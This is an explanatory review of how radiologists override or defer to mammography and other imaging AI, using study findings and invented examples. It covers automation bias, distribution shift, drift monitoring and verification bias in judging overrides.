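Agarwal and colleagues also considered liability. A radiologist who fears missing something might raise an estimate when the AI's is higher but never lower it when the AI's is lower. But radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and they became more accurate. This counts against liability as the main explanation in the experiment. However, the radiologists knew they were reading old cases, where a mistake could not lead to a lawsuit, so fear of liability may be stronger in a hospital.

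*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same underweighting in an experiment in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. Individual radiologists differ, and in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 48% improved with AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. A senior radiologist's override is therefore not necessarily better informed than a junior colleague's.

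### Which cancers each side misses

If radiologists sometimes see more than the AI in the same image, the cancers that only they find should differ from those that only the AI finds. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues compared these two groups in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025). They ran the Lunit software on 1,829 mammography examinations that radiologists had already read without AI, so the study shows disagreements rather than overrides. They then selected 15 cancers that the AI had missed and 11 that a radiologist had missed, and showed them to 14 other radiologists without any other information about the patients.

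The cancers that the AI missed were smaller than those that radiologists had missed, with a median size of 9 mm compared with 21 mm. They were also harder to see. The 14 radiologists reported no visible lesion in 29% of their assessments of the cancers the AI missed, compared with 16% for the other group. Their median estimate of the chance of cancer was also lower, at 15% compared with 30%.

van Winkel and colleagues suggest that radiologists tended to overlook cancers, whereas the AI tended to notice them but score them too low. The evidence for the second part is weak. A score below the threshold was the definition of an AI miss, so a low score cannot show whether the software noticed the tumour.

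The cancers that the AI missed were faint, so context may have helped the original radiologists find some of them. In five of the six sets of examinations, the radiologists had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not process. But the study does not compare cases with and without earlier images. Chance may also have contributed, because a cancer counted as an AI miss if even one of several radiologists had found it suspicious. The sample was also small, and 10 of the 11 cancers that radiologists missed came from a single centre in Padua.

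### The opposite failure: accepting a wrong answer

A 2026 eye-tracking study led by researchers at the University of Nottingham suggests that AI influences radiologists even when it misses a cancer, whereas radiologists who distrusted AI in general would pay it little attention. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how 10 readers judged 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

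| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity for the healthy women the AI flagged | 21% | 39% |

For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers also moved their eyes less, making 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers interpret this as a less thorough search when the AI had marked nothing in the right place. However, the difference is small and cannot show on its own that searching less caused the readers to miss cancers.

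The false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with AI, even though the software displayed three marks. The marks' low scores (35%, 35% and 10%) may have reassured the readers.

A general reluctance to recall women in the second round could also explain part of both results, since it would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. All the readers worked without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from that of the order. But their eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which is hard to explain by order alone. The readers also had little experience with AI, and regular users may behave differently.

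In the Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists withdrew some of their suspicions when they read the same images again with AI. First readers dropped 66 of their 321 positive assessments (21%), and 25 of those 66 women had cancer. The second reader dropped 102 of 251 (41%), and 32 of those women had cancer. First readers changed only two assessments from negative to positive, and the second reader changed four.

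In that study, neither the radiologists nor the AI had earlier scans or biopsy histories, so new information about the patient could not have prompted the changes. First readers dropped 29% of their positive assessments involving architectural distortion, a subtle sign, but only 8% of those involving calcifications, which are more obvious. Without an earlier scan, a radiologist who suspects a faint distortion may be unable to justify overriding a negative AI result.

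## What does an override rate reveal about distribution shift?

A hospital can count overrides every day, long before it knows which patients had cancer. If its radiologists start rejecting more AI flags, the cause may be a distribution shift, such as a new kind of patient or scanner, or the radiologists may have become stricter about which flags they accept. The override rate depends on the software, the patients and the radiologists, so a change in the rate is a reason to investigate but does not identify the cause.

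### Three kinds of shift

Researchers describe distribution shifts in probability notation, where X is the image and Y is the true diagnosis. P(X) is how common each kind of image is, P(Y) is how common the disease is, and P(Y|X) is how likely a patient with a given image is to have the disease.

- **Shift in the images (covariate shift):** P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. A new machine that produces brighter pictures is an example.
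- **Shift in prevalence:** P(Y) changes, but P(X|Y), the way diseased and healthy tissue look, does not. Cancer becomes more common but looks the same as before.
- **Shift in the relation between image and diagnosis (concept shift):** P(Y|X) changes in a way that prevalence alone cannot explain, so the same picture now implies a different risk.

*CHEXSTRAY* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of concept shift. Suppose a model predicts from a chest X-ray whether a patient with COVID-19 will die. As treatments improved, the same X-ray meant a lower risk of death than it had at the height of the pandemic.

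Definitions of prevalence shift vary. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, write that P(Y|X), the probability of disease given the image, stays the same. Strictly, this probability changes with prevalence if the disease still looks the same, because a suspicious shadow is more likely to be cancer where cancer is more common. Their experiments fit the definition above, since the researchers simulate a prevalence shift by changing only the proportions of diseased and healthy cases.

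### How an unrecorded fact changes what an image means

Concept shift does not require any change in the disease itself. It can come from a fact, C, that matters to the diagnosis but that the model does not receive, such as past surgery. The probability of cancer given the image is then an average over the possible values of C:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, c) × P(c|X), summed over every value c

Here P(Y|X, c) is the probability of cancer in patients with that image and that history, and P(c|X) is the share of patients with that image who have that history. A model that learns from images alone learns the average of these probabilities, weighted by the shares in its training data. If those shares change, the model's estimate becomes wrong, even if the risk for each type of patient stays the same. In that case, a radiologist who knows C can keep using the same risk estimates.

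An override rate can be high for years without any distribution shift. Even if surgical scars are as common among a clinic's patients as in the training data, a model that lacks this context will, from the first day, overestimate the risk for a woman whose distorted tissue is a scar and underestimate it for a woman with the same image and no scar. Many of the Aberdeen overrides were based on context, but that does not show that the women there differed from those in the training data.

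Google's mammography AI, which receives only the four images of the current examination, shows how large such a permanent gap can be. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it on the old mammograms of 115,973 British women. Among women attending for the first time, who had no earlier mammogram for comparison, the AI would have recalled 7.1%, and the first human reader recalled 11.8%. Among returning women, the figures work out at about 6.4% for the AI and 4.5% for the reader.

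The AI treated first-time and returning women almost alike, but the readers recalled far fewer returning women. Earlier mammograms probably explain much of this difference, although first-time attenders also tend to be younger. The AI and the readers assessed the mammograms separately, so these results show disagreement, not overrides. Still, if a clinic invited many more first-time attenders, its radiologists would probably disagree with the software in different ways, even if the software worked as before.

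### Two hospitals with nearly the same override rate

An invented example shows why the overall override rate cannot identify a shift. Two hospitals each screen 40,000 women a year with the same AI. At first, 5% of the women at each hospital have had breast surgery, and the radiologists know which ones. The AI flags 5% of women without past surgery; 10% of those flags are cancer, and the radiologists reject 60% of the flags. It flags 20% of women with past surgery; 2% of those flags are cancer, and the radiologists reject 90% of the flags.

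Then hospital A takes over patients from a surgical clinic, and the share of women with past surgery rises to 30%. At hospital B the patients stay the same, but the radiologists become stricter and reject 75% and 95% of the flags.

| | Both hospitals at first | Hospital A later | Hospital B later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with past surgery | 2,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| AI flags | 2,300 | 3,800 | 2,300 |
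| Flags rejected | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,805 |
| Override rate, all flags | 65.2% | 78.9% | 78.5% |
| Override rate, no past surgery | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Override rate, past surgery | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Cancers among the flags | 198 | 188 | 198 |
| PPV of flags | 8.6% | 4.9% | 8.6% |

The formula explains the fall in PPV at hospital A. The share of flagged women who had had surgery rose from 17.4% to 63.2%, so the chance that a flag was cancer fell from 8.6% (82.6% × 10% + 17.4% × 2%) to 4.9% (36.8% × 10% + 63.2% × 2%). At hospital B, a flag was as likely to be cancer as before.

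The overall override rate rose by almost the same amount at both hospitals, but the hospitals differ once patients are split by past surgery. At hospital A, the rate didn't change for patients with or without past surgery, while at hospital B it rose for both groups. The number of flags also helps tell the hospitals apart, since it grew by 65% at hospital A and stayed level at hospital B.

Comparing override rates by subgroup requires the hospital to have recorded who had surgery, and the relevant fact may be one that nobody thought to record. A rise in both subgroups also doesn't prove that the radiologists changed, because a new machine that caused poor flags in all women could have the same effect. To check, the hospital could give the radiologists the same set of old cases from time to time. If they rejected more of those flags than before, their own standards would have changed.

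The override rate's main advantage is speed. By a standard sample-size calculation (80% power, 5% significance), hospital A would need about 165 flags before and after the change to detect the rise in overrides. To detect the fall in PPV, it would need about 735 and would also have to wait for the outcomes, which verification bias would leave incomplete.

### A drop in performance with several possible causes

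An early study of a chest X-ray system shows that a fall in performance can be hard to explain afterwards. At a provincial hospital in northern Vietnam, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested software that classifies X-rays as normal or abnormal (*A clinical validation of VinDr-CXR*). They had trained it on images from other hospitals.

The software's F1 score was 0.831 in the developers' own tests but 0.653 on 6,285 examinations from the hospital. F1 is TP / (TP + (FP + FN) / 2), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and a perfect model scores 1. The radiologists' reports were the reference standard at the hospital, so the lower score reflects disagreement with those reports, not overrides or proven mistakes.

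Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the hospital's images may have differed from the training images, which would be a distribution shift, or that its radiologists may have had clinical information that the AI lacked, which could cause disagreement without a shift. They also acknowledge that some reports may have been wrong.

The way they classified the reports may have contributed too. A report counted as normal only if it contained a stock phrase for each of four regions of the chest. If a radiologist described a healthy chest in different words, the report counted as abnormal, and an AI that had correctly called the image normal appeared to have missed an abnormality.

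A change in prevalence could also lower the F1 score by itself. About 28% of the hospital's examinations were abnormal. Suppose, for illustration, that 46% of the developers' test set was abnormal, and that in both settings the model caught 83% of abnormal images and correctly cleared 86% of normal ones. Its F1 score would be 0.83 in the test set and 0.76 at the hospital, which would account for much of the drop, but not all of it.

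### New machines and new software

Equipment changes give clearer evidence of shift because researchers can see how one AI system responds to different kinds of images. In the next four studies, radiologists read the images without using the AI's results, so the studies show changes in the AI's flags and in disagreement, not in override rates.

Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. They had set its threshold using data from around 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging far more women than the first readers recalled, so the researchers raised the threshold.

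| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

At service 1, at least 66% of the AI's flags in the first period must have been for women the first reader did not recall, even if the AI had flagged everyone the reader did recall. After the adjustment, that minimum was 30%. If radiologists had been accepting or rejecting these flags, their override rate might have fallen by half within weeks, although the model had not changed.

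The software still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.98 for cancers found at screening in both the old and new data. But its threshold was in the wrong place, partly because of newer machines. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women examined on one Hologic model and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more specific, and the share of women with cancer differed between the two periods. Readers' decisions are therefore an unreliable baseline for judging whether an AI has drifted.

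Even a software update to the mammography machine can change how many women an AI would recall. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) examined three years of data from a British screening programme. The share of women whom the AI would have recalled roughly tripled after one such upgrade. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI would have recalled 277 of 303 cancers found at screening (91.4%) and 47 of 138 interval cancers (34.1%).

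If radiologists had seen those extra flags, they would presumably have rejected most of them, and the override rate would have jumped. The date of the jump would have strongly hinted at its cause. A gradual change in patients or staff doesn't produce a jump that can be dated.

A shift can also lower the AI's scores. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial system ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. They applied the same threshold, a score of 23 out of 100, to all three.

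| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median AI score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged by AI | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers flagged | 67 of 74 | 19 of 21 | 23 of 35 |
| Cancers per 100 flags | 2.4 | 1.6 | 8.0 |

The last row is calculated from the others. The AI missed a third of the cancers on the Philips machine, the largest share of the three, but its flags there were the most likely to be right. Radiologists who judged each flag well would therefore reject a smaller share of them on that machine than on the other two. Anyone who took a low override rate as a sign of good performance would conclude that the AI worked best on the Philips machine, despite the cancers it missed.

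Setting a separate threshold for each machine helped but did not solve the problem. The AI then flagged 27 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine, but Blum and colleagues still considered its performance poor. The vendor told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so a lack of Philips images is a plausible cause. Differences in image processing or in how staff positioned the women could also have contributed. The size of the gap is uncertain because the Philips group included only 35 cancers.

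Some AI systems are less sensitive to the machine. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared four algorithms on 112,621 normal mammograms from two British sites, one with Philips machines and one with GE. The algorithms estimated a woman's risk of developing breast cancer in the next few years rather than finding existing tumours. Three did about equally well at both sites. The fourth had an AUC of 0.62 on the Philips images and 0.69 on the GE images.

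The three algorithms with stable AUCs could still flag different proportions of women on different machines. An AUC depends only on how the software ranks the women, so halving every score from one machine would leave its AUC unchanged but could sharply reduce the number of women above a fixed threshold. Because each site had only one make of machine, the fourth algorithm's gap could come from differences between the women at each site rather than between the images.

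### Different patients

AI training data probably includes few images of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease, whose bones look unusual after repeated breaks and healing. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial fracture detector on 336 X-ray images of 48 such children. Its developers had not trained it specifically for this disease.

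Seven radiologists first marked the fractures without AI. In 86 instances, at least five of the seven disagreed with the AI's separate result, and the majority was right in 76 of them (88%). The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and marked one that was not there in the other 24.

The 86 instances were disagreements, not overrides, because the radiologists had not yet seen the AI's output. The 88% would also overestimate how often a single radiologist is right to override the AI, since five radiologists who agree are less likely to be wrong than one. Two specialists set the reference standard by consensus, so it reflected some of the human readers' habits of judgement.

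Individual medical histories cannot explain these disagreements, because the radiologists received neither the histories nor any earlier images. They did know the study's design, so they presumably knew that all the children had the disease. They may have had an advantage from experience with such bones or from knowing to expect fractures. Pauling and colleagues attribute the AI's weak results to the unusual patients. Accuracy was higher in an earlier study of other children, but their own study had no comparison group of children without the disease.

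AI results can also vary between larger groups of patients. A study led by Derek Nguyen of Duke University found more AI false positives among Black women. Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads* reports that age and breast density also influenced the AI's results. Nguyen told Healthcare in Europe that few databases for training AI are demographically diverse and that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require diverse data for validation.

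Too few Black women in the training data could explain the false positives, but that is hard to confirm unless vendors publish who was in those data. Kelly and colleagues, however, found no systematic disadvantage for any ethnic group with Google's system in Britain, although some of the groups were small. The software did tend to overestimate the risk for Asian women, mainly at thresholds outside the range the study used.

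If a group has more false positives, a clinic's override rate could rise when it starts to serve more patients from that group, as at hospital A. Nguyen's study examined the AI's results, not radiologists' responses to them, so it does not show whether radiologists would reject the extra flags.

### Monitors that do not wait for outcomes

Some researchers look for shifts without using overrides or diagnoses. They compare recent images and AI scores with a reference set from a period when the AI worked well.

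CheXstray, the monitor that Soin and colleagues built for chest X-rays, uses three kinds of information. It takes details such as the patient's age, the machine's manufacturer and the X-ray exposure from the data stored with each image. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers that describe its appearance. The third source is the AI's own scores. For each item, a statistical test measures how far the last 30 days differ from the reference set. CheXstray then combines the results:

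Overall score = Σ weight × (measure − usual value) / usual spread

The weights are larger for measures that moved together with the AI's accuracy in earlier data.

The researchers trained the AI only on frontal X-rays, then tested the monitor by adding side views to a stream of frontal ones. The AI's AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the monitor's score dropped to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUC fell to about 0.75 and the score to about −8. In another test, with X-rays of children, the monitor's score changed much more than the AI's accuracy did, so an alarm doesn't always mean that the AI has become much worse.

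Roschewitz and colleagues also tried to identify the type of shift. When their method detects a difference, it estimates the new prevalence from the AI's scores and resamples the reference set to match. They attribute the difference to prevalence if it then disappears, but if the images still differ, they conclude that the images have shifted, possibly along with prevalence.

The researchers found that monitoring scores alone is a poor way to notice new equipment. With 250 mammography examinations, a monitor that used only the scores detected 25% of the changes in the mix of machines, while nearly all the monitors that compared image features detected at least 80%. Monitoring the scores worked better for changes in prevalence. The AI model in the mammography test graded breast density, so the exact figures may differ for a cancer detector.

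Both methods assume that the relation between image and diagnosis stays the same. Soin and colleagues state this assumption and list the lack of clinical context in their public datasets as a limitation. A monitor that relies on images and scores provides no information about P(c|X), the share of patients with a given image who have a given history.

A hypothetical case shows what such a monitor would miss. Suppose 1,000 women have the same kind of hazy patch on their mammograms, and the AI flags all of them. In 80% of the women, an earlier scan shows the patch is old, and 1% of them have cancer. In the other 20%, the patch is new, and 10% of them have cancer. Then the clinic falls behind on appointments, so the gaps between screenings grow and the share of new patches rises to 50%.

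The chance that a patch is cancer nearly doubles, from 2.8% to 5.5%. If the patches look the same as before, the AI's scores stay the same, and a monitor of images and scores could not detect the change however many examinations it checked. But radiologists compare the images with earlier ones. If they reject 95% of the AI's flags on old patches and 40% on new ones, the override rate falls from 84% to 67.5%. The override rate can therefore change with the context even when the current images look the same.

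At hospital A, by contrast, monitoring would probably detect a change, because scars are visible and the number of flags rose by 65%. But Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a change in the images can alter the scores in much the same way as a change in prevalence. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that cancer had become more common, although the flags at hospital A contained slightly fewer cancers than before.

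### How automation bias can hide a shift

The override rate can reflect a shift only if radiologists keep judging the cases for themselves. If the radiologists at hospital A had begun to trust the AI more just as the surgical patients arrived, and had rejected 68% of the flags on those women instead of 90%, the overall override rate would have stayed at 65% even though the PPV of the flags had fallen from 8.6% to 4.9%. The hospital would have seen the change only by looking at the number of accepted flags, which would have risen from 800 to about 1,330.

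A shift that makes the AI miss cancers is harder to notice. When the AI fails to flag a tumour and the radiologist also misses it, as readers in the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment often did, the record shows agreement. If the AI's sensitivity fell, these false agreements could increase without any rise in overrides.

Blum and colleagues describe how this could happen in the Swiss programme. Radiologists there read mammograms from several machines. If they learn what a low score means on a Siemens machine and apply the same standard to a Philips one, they may dismiss a suspicious finding because its score seems reassuring. The researchers did not test this, because they calculated the scores afterwards from old examinations.

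The brittle-bone study does show how readers responded to an AI used on unfamiliar patients. At least eight weeks after their first reading, the same seven radiologists marked the same images again with the AI's output in view. On average, each withdrew about 35 marks in line with the AI, of which about 19 were false alarms and 16 were real fractures. They also added about 13 real fractures that the AI had marked.

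Overall accuracy improved because the radiologists raised fewer false alarms. But the average number of real fractures they found fell from 165 to 159 out of 206, and they agreed with one another more often. A count of second-round overrides would have left out the 16 fractures per reader that the radiologist found in the first round but dropped after the AI missed them. As in the Nottingham experiment, everyone read without AI first, so some of these changes may not have been due to the AI.

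## Why can an override not simply be treated as the correct answer?

When a radiologist dismisses an AI flag on a mammogram, the woman usually has no biopsy, so a hospital that counts the override as correct is assuming that she did not have cancer. It is easier to check an override when the radiologist recalls a woman whose AI result was negative, because the follow-up tests show whether she has cancer.

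This gap in testing creates verification bias, which *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (2011) called a common problem in imaging research. The bias affects estimates of how good the AI and the radiologists are, and it also affects what a new model learns from the radiologists' decisions.

### An example with 10,000 examinations

In this invented example, 60 of 10,000 screened women have cancer. The AI flags 600 examinations, and the radiologists see every flag before they decide. We assume for now that all 60 cancers were present at screening and that further tests find every cancer among the recalled women.

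| | Women | Cancers | Tested after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flag, recalled | 200 | 44 | Yes |
| AI flag, dismissed | 400 | 4 | No |
| No flag, recalled | 100 | 6 | Yes |
| No flag, not recalled | 9,300 | 6 | No |

The hospital soon knows about 50 cancers. It can leave the untested women out of its calculations or count them as healthy:

| | Untested women left out | Untested women counted as healthy | Truth |
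|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of AI | 88% (44 of 50) | 88% (44 of 50) | 80% (48 of 60) |
| Specificity of AI | 38% (94 of 250) | 94% | 94% |
| PPV of AI flags | 22% (44 of 200) | 7.3% (44 of 600) | 8% (48 of 600) |

Leaving out the untested women overstates the AI's sensitivity and greatly understates its specificity. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, describes this pattern as typical.

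Counting dismissals as benign distorts the comparison between the AI and the radiologists, even though 396 of the 400 overrides were right. Since the radiologists recalled all 50 known cancers, their sensitivity appears to be 100%, 12 points higher than the AI's. Their true sensitivity is 83% (50 of 60), only 3 points higher than the AI's true sensitivity. The four cancers that the AI flagged and the radiologists dismissed count as AI errors, because the AI is always marked wrong when a radiologist rejects its flag.

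### Testing a random sample of dismissed women

The hospital could invite 100 of the 400 dismissed women, chosen at random, for the tests they would have had if recalled. Each would represent four women, so each cancer in the sample would count as four. On average, the sample would contain one cancer, giving an estimate of four among the 400. Adding the 44 known cancers gives a total of 48 and the correct PPV of 8%.

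Any single sample may be well off the average:

| Cancers in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated cancers among the 400 | Estimated PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 42% | 4 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 21% | 8 | 8.7% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 12 or 16 | 9.3% or 10% |

Nearly a third of such samples would contain no cancers, making it look as if the radiologists never wrongly dismissed a flag. Even if the sample contains exactly one cancer, the 95% confidence interval for the number among all 400 women runs from 1 to 19, so the radiologists could have been wrong in anywhere from 1 in 400 overrides to 1 in 21.

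The sample also does little to correct the estimate of the AI's sensitivity, which depends on the six cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Counting the four extra cancers but not those six would give a sensitivity of 89% (48 of 54), slightly further from the true 80% than before. Random testing is unlikely to find the six, since a sample of 100 from the 9,300 remaining women would include none of them about 94% of the time.

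### Correcting the figures without a random sample

Calling women back at random means extra tests for many who are healthy. Statisticians have therefore looked for ways to use only the tests that doctors ordered anyway. In the best-known method, by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, the researcher takes the share of tested patients who were ill, separately for positive and negative results, and applies it to everyone with that result:

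corrected sensitivity = (N₊ × p₊) / (N₊ × p₊ + N₋ × p₋)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of patients with positive and negative results, and p₊ and p₋ are the shares of the tested patients in each group who were ill.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Sensitivity is 91% (50 of 55) among the biopsied patients alone. The correction formula estimates about 67 cancers among all patients with abnormal images and 50 among all those with normal images, which lowers sensitivity to 57%.

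In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of needle tests for breast cancer, the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

The correction is also fragile when few patients with negative results turn out to be ill, which is normal in screening. If the 40 biopsies after normal images had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with one cancer, 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86, which is about as precise as a study of 100 people who all had the test.

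A larger study would reduce that problem, but it would not rescue the method's main assumption. *Bias-corrected methods for estimating the receiver operating characteristic surface* (2015) writes it as:

Pr(V | T, A) = Pr(V | D, T, A)

Among patients with the same result under study and the same other recorded facts, those who have the disease must be no more likely to have the definitive test than those who are healthy.

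Radiologists' overrides break this assumption if the records contain only the AI's result. In the invented example, 22% of the recalled women with a flag and 6% of those without one had cancer. Applying the formula to all the women would therefore give 132 cancers among the 600 with a flag and 564 among the 9,400 without one. The total would be 696 in a population that has 60, and the AI's "corrected" sensitivity would be 19%.

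The formula fails because it assumes that the dismissed women were as likely to have cancer as the recalled ones. The radiologists separated the two groups using old scans, symptoms and their own reading of the image, and they did it well, since only 1% of the dismissed women had cancer. The better radiologists are at choosing whom to recall, the worse this correction performs. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that a test's predictive values also become biased when doctors use other patient information to decide whom to refer. This selection is why the PPV among recalled women was 22% when the true figure was 8%.

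Recording more context helps researchers correct for this. If the database shows which findings were unchanged since an earlier scan, they can apply the formula separately to stable and new findings. But the database will never include some of what guided the radiologist, such as a vague impression that a shadow looked wrong. When the choice of whom to test depends on unrecorded facts related to the disease, statisticians call the missing results "nonignorable". *Estimation of the Volume Under the ROC Surface* (2016) is one attempt to deal with such results.

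A second problem arises even with perfect records. If radiologists dismiss every flag on a stable finding, no woman with such a flag is tested, so there is no way to estimate the cancer rate among these women. Testing a random sample avoids both problems because chance decides who is tested.

Researchers working on prostate MRI face the same bias. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a London study of how clinical context affects AI, notes that men with low radiologist scores are less likely to have a biopsy. The team plans to assess the effect of this with inverse probability weighting. For example, if one in ten similar men has a biopsy, each of those biopsies counts ten times. The weights are right only if the recorded facts explain who had a biopsy. Newer techniques, such as those proposed in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin,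 Yusof and Nadaroglu, 2025), make the estimates more stable but still rely on this assumption.

### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

Follow-up can show whether some overrides were correct. A cancer that a radiologist dismissed may be found as an interval cancer or at the next screening round, and researchers can use cancer registers to link it to the original examination. This takes years, and the outcomes of the alerts that radiologists declined in PRAIM are still unknown. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study with three years of follow-up, notes that few evaluations of AI have data on interval cancers or the next round.

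A later cancer is also weaker evidence than a biopsy at the time of screening, because the tumour may not have been there yet. Researchers try to settle this by re-examining the old mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), reviewers found no sign of cancer in 69% of 119 cases from a Swiss programme. The share was 61% in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021) and 41% of 46 cases in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*.

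The share was lower still in an American study, *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025). Of 148 interval cancers, 6% had become visible only after the screening and 24% were occult (not shown by mammograms). The study included only cancers diagnosed within 12 months, which leaves less time for new tumours to grow. Reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer may also see signs they would otherwise have overlooked, so classifying a cancer as "missed" or "not visible" is partly a matter of judgement.

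In the invented example, if four of the six cancers that surfaced among the unflagged women had been new tumours, the AI's sensitivity at screening would be 86% (48 of 56), not 80%. But a mammogram without visible signs does not prove that there was no tumour, so the right figure could be anywhere between the two.

The same American study shows why follow-up is still worth the wait. The AI had given a high score to 90% of the examinations in which reviewers later judged that a radiologist had missed a visible cancer. But a high score does not mean that the AI had found the tumour. In the study of 46 tomosynthesis cases, the AI had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* describes a stricter count by Manisha Bahl and colleagues, who credited the AI only when it marked the exact site, as it did in 73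 of 224 interval cancers (33%). These figures measure discordance, not overrides. A hospital that follows up its overrides would need to make the same check on location before calling one a mistake.

Some women also disappear from the records. Suppose three of the four cancers among the 400 dismissed women are diagnosed within three years, while the fourth woman moves abroad and is diagnosed there. Two other women in the group develop new tumours. The register then shows five cancers, close to the true four, but only three of them were present when the radiologist decided. In a larger group, the missing cancers and the new ones may not offset each other.

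Studies check for cancer differently depending on whether the radiologist recalls the woman or dismisses the AI's flag. A slow-growing tumour counts as cancer if a biopsy finds it after a recall. If the radiologist dismisses the flag and the tumour causes no trouble before follow-up ends, the same woman counts as healthy. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that such a difference can bias the results in either direction.

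### How good are experts' labels?

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) presents evidence against relying on a radiologist's considered opinion as a label, even if one argues that it is the best available. The evidence comes from eleven months of observation in the radiology department of an American hospital, where managers, most of them practising radiologists, were evaluating five AI tools. All five had impressive published accuracy but disappointed in the hospital's own trials.

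The managers first blamed the tools and then began to question the labels. They learned that the experts who labelled cases for the mammography tool had worked without earlier images, so that humans and AI would have the same information. The managers regarded comparing earlier images as essential in normal practice. When the hospital ran its own trials of the two breast tools, it used one radiologist's opinion as the truth for most cases. One manager asked, "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?"

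Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish between "know-what", the answer an expert gives, and "know-how", the practices the expert uses to reach it, such as comparing scans and weighing a patient's history. A label records only the answer, so an AI can match the labels closely and still lack the know-how that makes the expert reliable in difficult cases.

Part of this criticism applies less to overrides than to labels made for a research project. A radiologist who overrides an AI in the clinic can usually consult old scans, which the labellers did not have. But the override still lacks outside confirmation, and the context behind it is lost once it becomes a label. The study observed one hospital and did not measure error rates, so it cannot be used to estimate how often labels are wrong. Some of the tools may simply have been bad. The brain tumour software, for example, marked part of a patient's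 scalp as tumour.

Whether an AI appears to help can depend on whose labels are used to score the results. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes an experiment in which 51 school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on labels from a public database. Against that database's labels, the students scored 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it (p=0.002). Against labels from a separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees, they scored 78.4% without it and 80.8% with it, a difference that could have been chance (p=0.178).

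If the AI and the labels share a mistake, a student who follows the AI is marked right and one who correctly overrides it is marked wrong. This may have inflated the first result. But the panel had called 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, so the second comparison used only 27 images and had less power to detect a benefit. The panel members also agreed poorly with one another, so their labels are a doubtful replacement.

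### What a new model learns from overrides

Developers need many labelled images to update a model, and overrides provide them without extra labelling work. If the hospital in the invented example labelled every woman without a cancer diagnosis as healthy, 10 of the 60 cancers would have the wrong label. A new model that reproduced those labels exactly would seem to have 100% sensitivity, though it would find only 50 of the 60 cancers.

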